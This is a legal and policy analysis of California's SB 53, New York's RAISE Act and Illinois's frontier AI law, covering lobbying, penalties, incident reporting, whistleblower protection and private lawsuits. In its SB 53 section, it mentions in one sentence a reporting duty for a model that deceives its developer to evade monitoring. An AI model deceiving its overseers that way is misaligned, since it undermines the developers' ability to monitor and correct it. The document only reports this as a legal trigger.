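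The coalition had more success in narrowing the ban on misleading statements. In July it wanted the ban to cover only intentional falsehoods or, failing that, only intentional or reckless ones. The final act instead exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that reasonably trusts a test result that turns out to be wrong, but not one that sincerely but unreasonably believes its model is safe.

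The legislature went further than the printed requests in narrowing which incidents developers must report. In the July version of the bill, any theft of model weights counted as a critical safety incident. Now a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government steals a company's weights, the company does not have to report it under SB 53 until someone is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away, which makes such a theft dangerous in itself. The legislature also dropped a requirement that developers report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds.

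Some categories still do not require harm. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The coalition had asked lawmakers to remove "vague triggers", and Chamber of Progress, another trade association, had objected to liability based on what a model might enable. Neither group, in its letter as the committee printed it, proposed exempting thefts that had not yet injured anyone.

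Contractors lost their whistleblower protection in a similar way. The July text counted contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as employees if they worked on catastrophic risk. The coalition objected that calling contractors employees might cause disputes about their status under other laws. It suggested the term "covered person" instead, which it said could include both employees and contractors. The legislature adopted the term "covered employee" and left contractors out. The Assembly committee pointed out that the bill would no longer protect auditors and red-teamers, outside experts who test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

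Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another co-sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had also privately pressed Wiener's team to consider how protected insiders could harm them by revealing proprietary information.

The legislature made at least one change against the coalition's wishes, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The coalition had argued that the bill should target dangerous models rather than large companies.

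### What the legislature got in return

In its September letter, the trade groups' coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the new text had appeared only days before.

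Anthropic endorsed the bill. It was not on the committee's list of supporters in July but was on the list in September. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure and for requiring developers to keep their published commitments or "face monetary penalties". The letter did not condition this support on any of the late amendments, so it does not show that Anthropic traded its endorsement for them.

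OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that companies that complied with federal or international frameworks count as complying with state rules. The act partly grants this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance as an alternative for incident reporting if they are at least as strict, but the office cannot do the same for international frameworks. The San Francisco Public Press found no large AI company other than Anthropic that publicly supported the bill.

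Newsom's signature was probably the more valuable return. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while trying to persuade Newsom to sign. The governor's office took part in discussions of the amendments, but no public document shows what Newsom or his staff asked for. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

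### The employee's lawsuit

SB 53 kept its original provision for private lawsuits, but only for employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the act or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

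Whistleblower reports also matter for the civil penalty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the protections as a way to enforce the act's transparency rules. Since developers no longer send incident reports to the attorney general, an employee may be the first to tell that office about a violation. The legislature excluded contractors and most staff from the protections, which reduced the number of people who could safely do so.

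Employees have to enforce the protection against retaliation themselves. Retaliation is not one of the four failures in the penalty clause, so the attorney general cannot seek the $1 million for it. A temporary injunction is fairly easy to obtain, because the court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The injunction stays in force while the company appeals.

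It is less certain whether an employee can recover money beyond legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note, says employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts litigation over the available remedies. The act provides for injunctions and legal fees but does not mention damages, so Tech Policy Press' reading is closer to the text. The sums at stake could be large. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a United States Senate committee in 2024 that people who left the company risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

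### Are the protections too weak?

Several of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, found the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained that employees would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was catastrophic enough to qualify. Booth (2025) reported in *Time* that critics wanted the law to cover smaller risks as well.

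The San Francisco Public Press went further and misread the act, claiming that it does not protect employees who raise a problem before it causes harm, except when they predict a catastrophe. The act defines most kinds of critical safety incident as involving death or injury. That definition determines what developers must report and which employees are covered, but it does not limit what a covered employee may disclose. A safety researcher who finds that the company has skipped a test promised in its framework can report it at once, because breaking the framework violates the act. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law applied before harm occurred, he correctly answered, "I think it would be before or after."

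Rosenberg's objection is stronger, although employees need only reasonable cause for their belief. A danger that might kill 20 people falls below the threshold, so if it breaks no law, an employee who reports it has no protection under SB 53.

Staff outside the safety teams have some protection. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, now including violations of SB 53. A salesperson who learned about the skipped test could therefore rely on the older statute. The Chamber of Commerce coalition cited this coverage to argue that SB 53 needed no whistleblower chapter. But section 1102.5 does not protect people who report dangers that break no law, and it does not cover contractors, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

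Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about unsafe practices that may be legal, and said it was the first that he knew of to do so. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and covered contractors too. Gandhi argued that if too many people qualified, some would use the protections unfairly against their employers, and that the sponsors had taken the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. Concern for trade secrets is a reason to limit what people may disclose and to whom, which the act already does by protecting only reports to officials and within the company. It is a weaker reason to exclude the outside testers whom developers hire to find dangers. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the act.

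## New York's RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

New York's frontier AI law began as a stricter bill and ended as a close copy of SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a matching bill on 27 March. The legislature passed a shorter version on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace it, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

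No version of the RAISE Act created a crime or gave the general public a right to sue, and every version left the main penalties to the attorney general. The legislature and the governor changed the size of those penalties, which failures they covered, and how the bill treated employees.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
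| Maximum for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who can ask for an injunction under the act | Attorney general, and employees over retaliation | Attorney general | No provision |
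| Protection for employees | Yes, including contractors | None | None |
| Private right of action for the public | None, but no clause denying one | Expressly denied | Expressly denied |
| New crime | None | None | None |

Hochul signed the June text unchanged on 19 December, so the $30 million penalty became law. The act was to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the amending bill passed the Assembly on 11 March but did not reach Hochul until 20 March. She signed it a week later, and it postponed the whole act to 2027, so on a literal reading the stronger law was in force for eight days.

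### What legislators cut before the vote

SB 1047 inspired the first draft, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Like the California bill, the March text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), tied penalties to the cost of computing power. Its percentages were half of SB 1047's, but they applied to the combined cost of all a developer's frontier models. A company counted as a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million training such models, so the maximum penalty for a first violation was always above $5 million.

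By June, legislators had replaced the percentages with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts the percentages would have produced for a developer that had spent $200 million. Developers that had spent less now faced a higher maximum, while one that had spent $1 billion faced at most $10 million for a first violation instead of $50 million.

The RAISE Act never had a criminal clause for New York to delete. The March text required the lead auditor to sign a certificate of the audit's results, but not under penalty of perjury. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, Bores said he had given leading AI companies an early draft a year earlier. California had deleted SB 1047's perjury clause about two months before that, so he may have had no criminal provision to copy.

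The March text neither granted nor denied a private right of action. The version of 9 June, which the legislature passed three days later, included a clause denying one. New York courts can infer a right to sue from a statute that does not mention one, but they are reluctant to do so when the legislature has chosen a public enforcer. The clause therefore ruled out only a claim that courts were already unlikely to allow.

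Employees lost more, because the March text had protected them from retaliation for telling the company or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Contractors, unpaid advisers on these risks and corporate officers counted as employees. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary injunction, and the attorney general could recover up to $10,000 for them.

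A reader's comment on *RTFB*, thezvi's detailed reading of the bill, dates the removal of this section to the 9 June version. The blog post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* also lists yearly audits and a clause that let courts look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability among the provisions dropped after the previous draft.

Bores said the employee section was dropped because his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, MultiState reported. He was largely right, because section 740 of that law protects employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can sue their employer themselves and recover lost pay, which the March text did not allow. But section 740 does not cover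 unpaid advisers, and an employee worried about a poorly understood model may struggle to show that the danger is specific.

The other cuts are harder to explain. According to thezvi, Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called legislators. This is evidence that the firm lobbied against the June text, but it does not connect the firm to any particular deletion.

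### Stopping a dangerous release

The June text would still have given the attorney general an unusual power to ask a court to block a model's release before anyone was hurt. The New York State Senate's 9 June version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the attorney general could have sought a penalty or an injunction for a breach of this or any other duty the bill placed on the developer.

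Developers also had to send their safety protocols and incident reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. If the attorney general asked, they had to show the protocol with only the redactions federal law required.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", an issue he called common to many laws. A judge would have made the final decision in any lawsuit, but a developer would have had to guess what a judge would decide before launching a product, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the launch.

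The final act has no such prohibition. A developer must write a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and must follow that framework, so the attorney general can penalise a release that violates it. If the framework allows a risky release, the act gives the attorney general no way to stop it. The rewrite also removed the injunction clause, although New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegal acts in business.

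### How chapter amendments favour the governor

The June bill passed the Assembly by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1, based on adding up the party tallies that thezvi gives. Margins that large would have put the sponsors in a strong position in most legislatures.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. She and the legislative leaders agree on the changes, she signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill that amends it. By custom, the legislature waits until she asks for a bill before sending it to her. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on amendments, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The RAISE Act passed on 12 June but did not reach Hochul until 9 December, so the sponsors had until 20 December to reach an agreement.

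A veto would almost certainly have been final. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) describes overrides as "unheard of in Albany", even though more than 60 of the bills Hochul vetoed that year had passed unanimously. She vetoed 140 of the 856 bills the legislature passed and negotiated amendments to another 88. The sponsors' large majorities therefore helped them little, and they had to weigh any offer from her against having no law.

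Once the governor signs, the original text is law, and she needs the legislature to pass the amendment it agreed to. Legislators could in theory refuse, but they will want her to sign other bills, and she has more power than they do in the yearly budget negotiations. The custom has survived a change of party control. After Democrats won the state Senate, the legislature passed six amendments in 2019 to bills from the previous year, according to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), though those bills had faced almost no opposition.

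Hochul's threat to veto the RAISE Act may have been weaker than usual. Transformer reported in October that insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially since California had just enacted SB 53. It also cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. After a veto, she would have had to explain why New York should have no frontier AI law when California did. This may be why the sponsors got better terms than she first offered.

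### Hochul's draft and the compromise

Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an…* reported this in December, citing two anonymous sources who had seen the draft. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* also describes her proposal as a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. The proposal capped penalties at $1 million, defined a large developer by revenue instead of spending on computing power, and dropped the ban on unsafe releases.

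One of Lapowsky's sources described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it." City & State reported that the two sides at first seemed deadlocked, because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and the sponsors could not accept it.

The sponsors then won several changes. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as in the June text, instead of SB 53's 15 days. The 72 hours begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, whereas Hochul's draft required a description of how the company "approaches" it. The $3 million maximum for later violations must also have come from these negotiations, since Hochul's draft had capped every penalty at $1 million.

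The sponsors could not keep the spending test for large developers. That test would have covered a company like Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models while earning no revenue, Transformer reported. The sponsors also lost the rules on distillation, a technique for training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping these rules "let China off the hook", because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly trained models by distillation.

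Hochul's rewrite made the act stricter in two ways. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also followed SB 53 by dropping the June text's requirement that the attorney general prove a developer knew its statements were false or misleading.

The final text still shows its origins in California's SB 53. The findings at the start of the New York State Senate's bill list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. The same phrase appears in SB 53, and wildfires are a more obvious concern in California.

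### An office that developers pay for

The largest addition to SB 53's model is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Gounardes counted the office among the sponsors' gains, although the June text did not include it.

Developers send the office incident reports and summaries of risks from the internal use of models, and members of the public can also report incidents. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Under the June text, the attorney general would have received developers' incident reports directly.

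Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata" shares, though the act does not specify how to calculate each share. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. This funding avoids a problem that arose in California, where the attorney general's department said it could not absorb the cost of an earlier version of SB 53. But the developers' payments cover the cost of "administering the obligations" in the act, which probably does not include the attorney general's lawsuits.

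A large developer may not build, release or run frontier models in the state unless it has made its payment and has an up-to-date disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it.

The filing requirement resembles a licensing scheme, but the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous or order a developer to stop. At $1,000 a day, a company that filed nothing for a year would owe the office $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The attorney general might also be able to seek a penalty of up to $1 million, because the main penalty clause covers failure to transmit a required document.

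The office's power to make rules may matter more than its power to impose penalties. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information gathered after an incident, and to send the office their frameworks. If a rule required a new document, the attorney general could probably also seek penalties from a developer that failed to produce it. Without a new vote in the legislature, the office could then expand the duties that the attorney general enforces. California gave no agency a comparable power.

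### Lobbying and campaign money

Opponents spent heavily against the bill after it passed, while Hochul was considering it. American Innovators Network, an industry group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025, according to Transformer. From the beginning of June, it also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

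The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress argued in its letter that the bill had no clear policy rationale or "concrete benefit to public welfare". Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his children's safety bill two years earlier.

Bores himself also became a target because he was running for Congress. In the week that Hochul's draft became public, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running an advertisement against him that attacked the RAISE Act. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

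Because the congressional primary was still many months away, Lapowsky suggested that the advertisement might also have been meant to influence Hochul. One of the anonymous sources agreed, saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". The source had read her draft but was guessing, and did not claim to know her reasons. On the other side, Bores had raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at an October fundraiser. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

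Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft went beyond what the group had asked for. This suggests that she was not simply doing what the industry wanted. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, citing The New York Times, reported that the president of a technology trade association had asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Both accounts could be true if the industry wanted some of SB 53's terms and Hochul took nearly all of them.

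### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, and in 2025 it considered doing so. In May, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act between those two votes.

President Donald Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* questioned why supporters had first tried legislation if the president could preempt state laws alone.

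Trump signed the order too late for it to explain Hochul's opening draft. Axios reported on the draft the day he signed, and Lapowsky had reported on it earlier. Hochul may have expected the order, since Trump had already announced it. But in the week after the signing, she accepted shorter reporting deadlines, higher penalties for repeat violations and an office with rulemaking powers. These changes moved the text further from California's, whereas fear of the order should have moved it closer.

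The Justice Department could also argue that New York is regulating business in other states. The dormant commerce clause, a legal doctrine, lets courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. MultiState suggests that the act's scope clause may help New York answer this argument, because it limits the act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Legislators had added that clause by June, long before Trump's order, so it was not a concession to him.

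### Why the penalty fell to $1 million

The documented reason for cutting the penalty from $10 million is that Hochul insisted on SB 53's text, which capped penalties at $1 million. Her reasons for wanting that text are less clear.

Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Hochul's approval memorandum criticized the June bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She presented the agreed changes as clarifications and mentioned "standardized criteria" for the developers' frameworks, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The need for specificity is a reasonable argument for rewriting a duty to use "appropriate" safeguards, but it does not explain the lower penalty, because $10 million is as specific as $1 million.

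A wish to make compliance easier also does not explain why Hochul changed the penalties. A company can use the same documents and reporting procedures whatever the maximum penalty is, so she could have adopted all of California's duties and kept New York's original penalties.

The lower penalty most likely came with the rest of the text New York copied from California's SB 53. Copying also explains why the injunction clause disappeared, and why New York adopted California's narrow rule that a theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. New York could have made these changes without anyone in Albany arguing for each one, because California's legislature had already made the choices. California's lobbyists may therefore have influenced New York's law indirectly, through SB 53.

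Hochul may have chosen SB 53 partly because its penalties were low, or the campaign against the bill may have made her look for a weaker alternative. The timing is consistent with both explanations, but no public letter or statement connects the lobbying, the super PAC or Trump's order to the penalty clause.

Copying from SB 53 explains less about why the attorney general enforces the act, because the March text already relied on the attorney general for enforcement. The bill had followed SB 1047 on this point before Hochul replaced the bill's text with language from SB 53.

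### Should New York have matched California?

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required in New York and California as identical, so a developer can write each document once for both states. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the amended act as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action.

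Matching California's SB 53 also weakens an argument for federal preemption. In an advertisement, Leading the Future accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules", which is harder to claim if the states have nearly the same rules. Congress may still preempt state laws, though. Lapowsky reported that some people had proposed SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, and its text becomes easier to present as the consensus as more states adopt it.

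Critics of matching SB 53 worried that it would limit what later state laws required. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". If each new state copies the weakest existing law, companies that won concessions in one legislature do not have to win them again in the next. Bores argued that the compromise had avoided this outcome and had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". He has a point about the duties, since New York set a shorter deadline and created a new office, and Illinois later went further by requiring audits. He is less convincing on penalties and unsafe releases, where New York gave up most of what had made its bill stronger.

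The two sides are closer than they seem, because a state can set a stricter rule without creating a patchwork of conflicting state rules. A company that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. Conflicting definitions are more of a burden, since a company may have to assess the same event twice. New York could have used California's definitions and still set higher penalties or banned unreasonably dangerous releases.

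The critics also argued that a copy would be pointless because the largest developers already had to comply with SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill. But even an exact copy would have added a second enforcer. If California's attorney general lacks the staff or the will to sue a developer that breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can still bring a case over a model available in New York. A developer that breaks both laws could also owe penalties in both states.

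## Illinois, private lawsuits and why frontier laws leave them out

The frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in 2026 expressly denies a private right of action, and the bill never contained one. Illinois had seemed the state most likely to let private people enforce such a law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the best-known American technology law that private people can enforce, and it has cost Facebook, Google and many smaller companies large sums.

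### How the biometric act works

BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and get the person's written consent. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. It may not sell the data, and with a few exceptions it may not share it without consent.

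Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), "any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A successful plaintiff recovers $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if those are higher. The court can also award legal fees and an injunction. The fixed sums matter because hardly anyone could prove how much a wrongly collected fingerprint had harmed them. BIPA gives the attorney general no enforcement role, which makes it nearly the reverse of the frontier laws, which attorneys general enforce and which leave out private lawsuits.

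In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice or consent. The park argued that the boy had suffered no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he did not need to show any, because losing control over his biometric data was itself the injury the legislature meant to prevent.

This made class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, very valuable. In January 2020, Facebook offered $550 million to settle a suit over scanning faces in users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. It raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned the amount, and the settlement was approved in 2021. Google later paid $100 million over a similar feature that grouped faces in Google Photos. Many other defendants were ordinary employers whose workers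 clocked in by fingerprint.

The first BIPA case to reach a jury was against the railway company BNSF, whose contractor had scanned truck drivers' fingerprints. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and the judge entered judgment for $228 million. The judge later threw out that amount, because BIPA allows the fixed damages but does not require them, and a jury should have decided how much to award. BNSF settled for $75 million.

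### White Castle and the 2024 amendment

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* that people had five years to sue, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company broke the law every time it scanned a finger without consent, not just the first time. Employees of White Castle, a hamburger chain, scanned their fingers to see their pay slips and use company computers. The company estimated that damages for up to 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion, or about 1,800 scans per employee at $1,000 each.

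The court split four to three. The majority noted that judges could award less than the maximum, and it invited the legislature to reconsider the statute. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its own estimate.

The legislature responded by amending the law in 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and that person can recover once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. Under the amended law, damages for collecting fingerprints from White Castle's 9,500 employees would have been between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. The amendment kept the private right of action and the fixed damages.

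FastDemocracy's bill record, *BIPA-PROCEDURE-DAMAGES* (2024), lists TechNet as a supporter and Senator Mary Edly-Allen as a co-sponsor. Edly-Allen, who sponsored the frontier bill in the Senate two years later, had therefore already sided with business on limiting damages, though not on ending private suits.

### What the frontier law provides

The Illinois frontier bill had a much shorter drafting history than the California and New York bills. The Senate president filed SB 315 as a placeholder in January 2025. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed the first substantive text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

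The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor penalizes the same four failures as SB 53, plus skipping an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. The penalty clause does not mention injunctions. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

The act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so cities such as Chicago could not pass ordinances that let their residents sue.

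The Illinois General Assembly's first amendment, dated 11 May, allowed only the attorney general to seek the penalty and did not mention private suits. The second, filed on 19 May, changed "only" to "exclusively" and added that nothing in the act should "be construed to establish a private right of action".

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the amendments reflected requests from the emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but did not identify which of them wanted this clause. It summarised the clause as clarifying "that no civil liability is created", which is too broad. The act creates liability to the state and preserves people's existing rights to sue under other laws. The Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* more accurately described the clause as opening no new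 pathway for private suits.

Illinois most likely took the clause from New York. The second amendment also added disclosure statements, fees and daily filing penalties, all of which New York had enacted two months earlier along with its own clause denying private suits. Supporters wanted the states' laws to match, and even an opponent, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, complained that Illinois was departing from a common framework.

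Kudon said audits would be expensive for start-ups, though the requirement applies only to large frontier developers. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill did not provide for private suits, so neither needed to argue against them.

### OpenAI's liability shield

Earlier in the year, Illinois legislators had a more consequential dispute about private lawsuits, over a bill that would have taken away existing rights to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, provided that a frontier developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or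 $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

If a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, and 200 people died, their families could ordinarily sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness or intent if the developer had the required documents. This protection would not have applied if the same carelessness had killed 20 people, because the bill covered only very large harms.

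OpenAI supported SB 3444, telling *Wired* that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness was an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, where the law often ignores the defendant's state of mind.

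Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, that combined frontier safety with child protection. It also relied on the attorney general, who could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers and $50,000 from large chatbot providers.

Both companies then supported SB 315, though neither got everything it wanted. The bill gave victims no new claims and left their existing ones intact. Stronger liability was an option. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that he had worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase AI developers' liability.

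### Do private suits force companies to settle?

Business groups mainly object that private rights of action lead companies to settle weak cases because they cannot risk losing. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce made this kind of argument against state privacy bills, warning that private suits would bring "another BIPA style disaster".

The history of biometric lawsuits partly supports the objection. The class that sued Facebook had roughly seven million members, so damages at $5,000 each could have reached $35 billion. A company facing damages that large has reason to settle even if it expects to win. But large potential damages don't show that the claims were weak. Facebook did not obtain the written consent that BIPA requires, and a company could usually have complied by having people sign a short form.

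The pressure also came from three specific features of BIPA. The law sets fixed damages, does not require plaintiffs to prove harm and, until 2024, treated every scan as a separate violation. A legislature can let people sue without including any of these features.

Those features would work even worse in a frontier law. A court can count the people whose fingerprints a company collected illegally, but a missing safety framework affects every resident equally. If each of Illinois's 12.7 million residents could claim $1,000 because a developer published its framework late, the developer would owe $12.7 billion, while the attorney general can seek at most $1 million.

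The legislature wrote BIPA's duties, but under frontier laws a developer writes its own safety framework and can owe a penalty for breaking it. Greater potential liability gives the developer more reason to promise little. Illinois's audits would add to this effect, because auditors must describe material deviations from the act's requirements and developers must publish the report with redactions. With a private right of action, plaintiffs' lawyers could use each report as a list of claims. The incentive to promise little is a good reason to avoid fixed damages for broken promises, although the attorney general's penalties create a weaker version of it.

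### Would courts give inconsistent answers?

A private right of action can also produce conflicting interpretations, as it did under BIPA, because many plaintiffs bring cases before many judges. Companies did not learn until 2023, fifteen years after the act passed, whether scanning the same finger twice counted as one violation or two. Federal courts disagreed about whether people could sue there without an injury beyond the violation itself. After the 2024 amendment, federal trial judges in Chicago disagreed about whether the new limit on damages applied to earlier violations.

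A single public enforcer can choose its cases and take a consistent position. This matters more under the frontier laws because they use uncertain terms such as "materially misleading" and "catastrophic risk". But judges still decide what the terms mean, and attorneys general in three states may disagree with one another.

An attorney general who never sues also leaves the questions unanswered. Texas has had a biometric law similar to BIPA since 2009. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it, which run up to $25,000 per violation, and the office did not file its first case until February 2022. Businesses in Texas had almost no judgments to guide them during those thirteen years, though they also avoided contradictory ones.

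### The missing plaintiff

The argument that best fits frontier laws is that nobody can sue before a catastrophe. A developer that skips a test for biological weapons risk may slightly increase the danger to millions of people without injuring any of them. Federal courts require plaintiffs to have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 6,332 people as possible terrorists but had not sent their files to anyone. The United States Supreme Court held that they could not recover damages in federal court because a risk that never materialised was not a concrete injury.

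State courts do not have to follow that rule, and state legislatures can give people the right to sue. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals, lets any person sue in the public interest after giving public prosecutors 60 days' notice. The plaintiff need not have been injured and keeps a quarter of any civil penalty. The law has produced many warnings, but also many small settlements in which most of the money goes to lawyers. A frontier law could copy this approach, but few members of the public could judge whether a developer had tested a model properly, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

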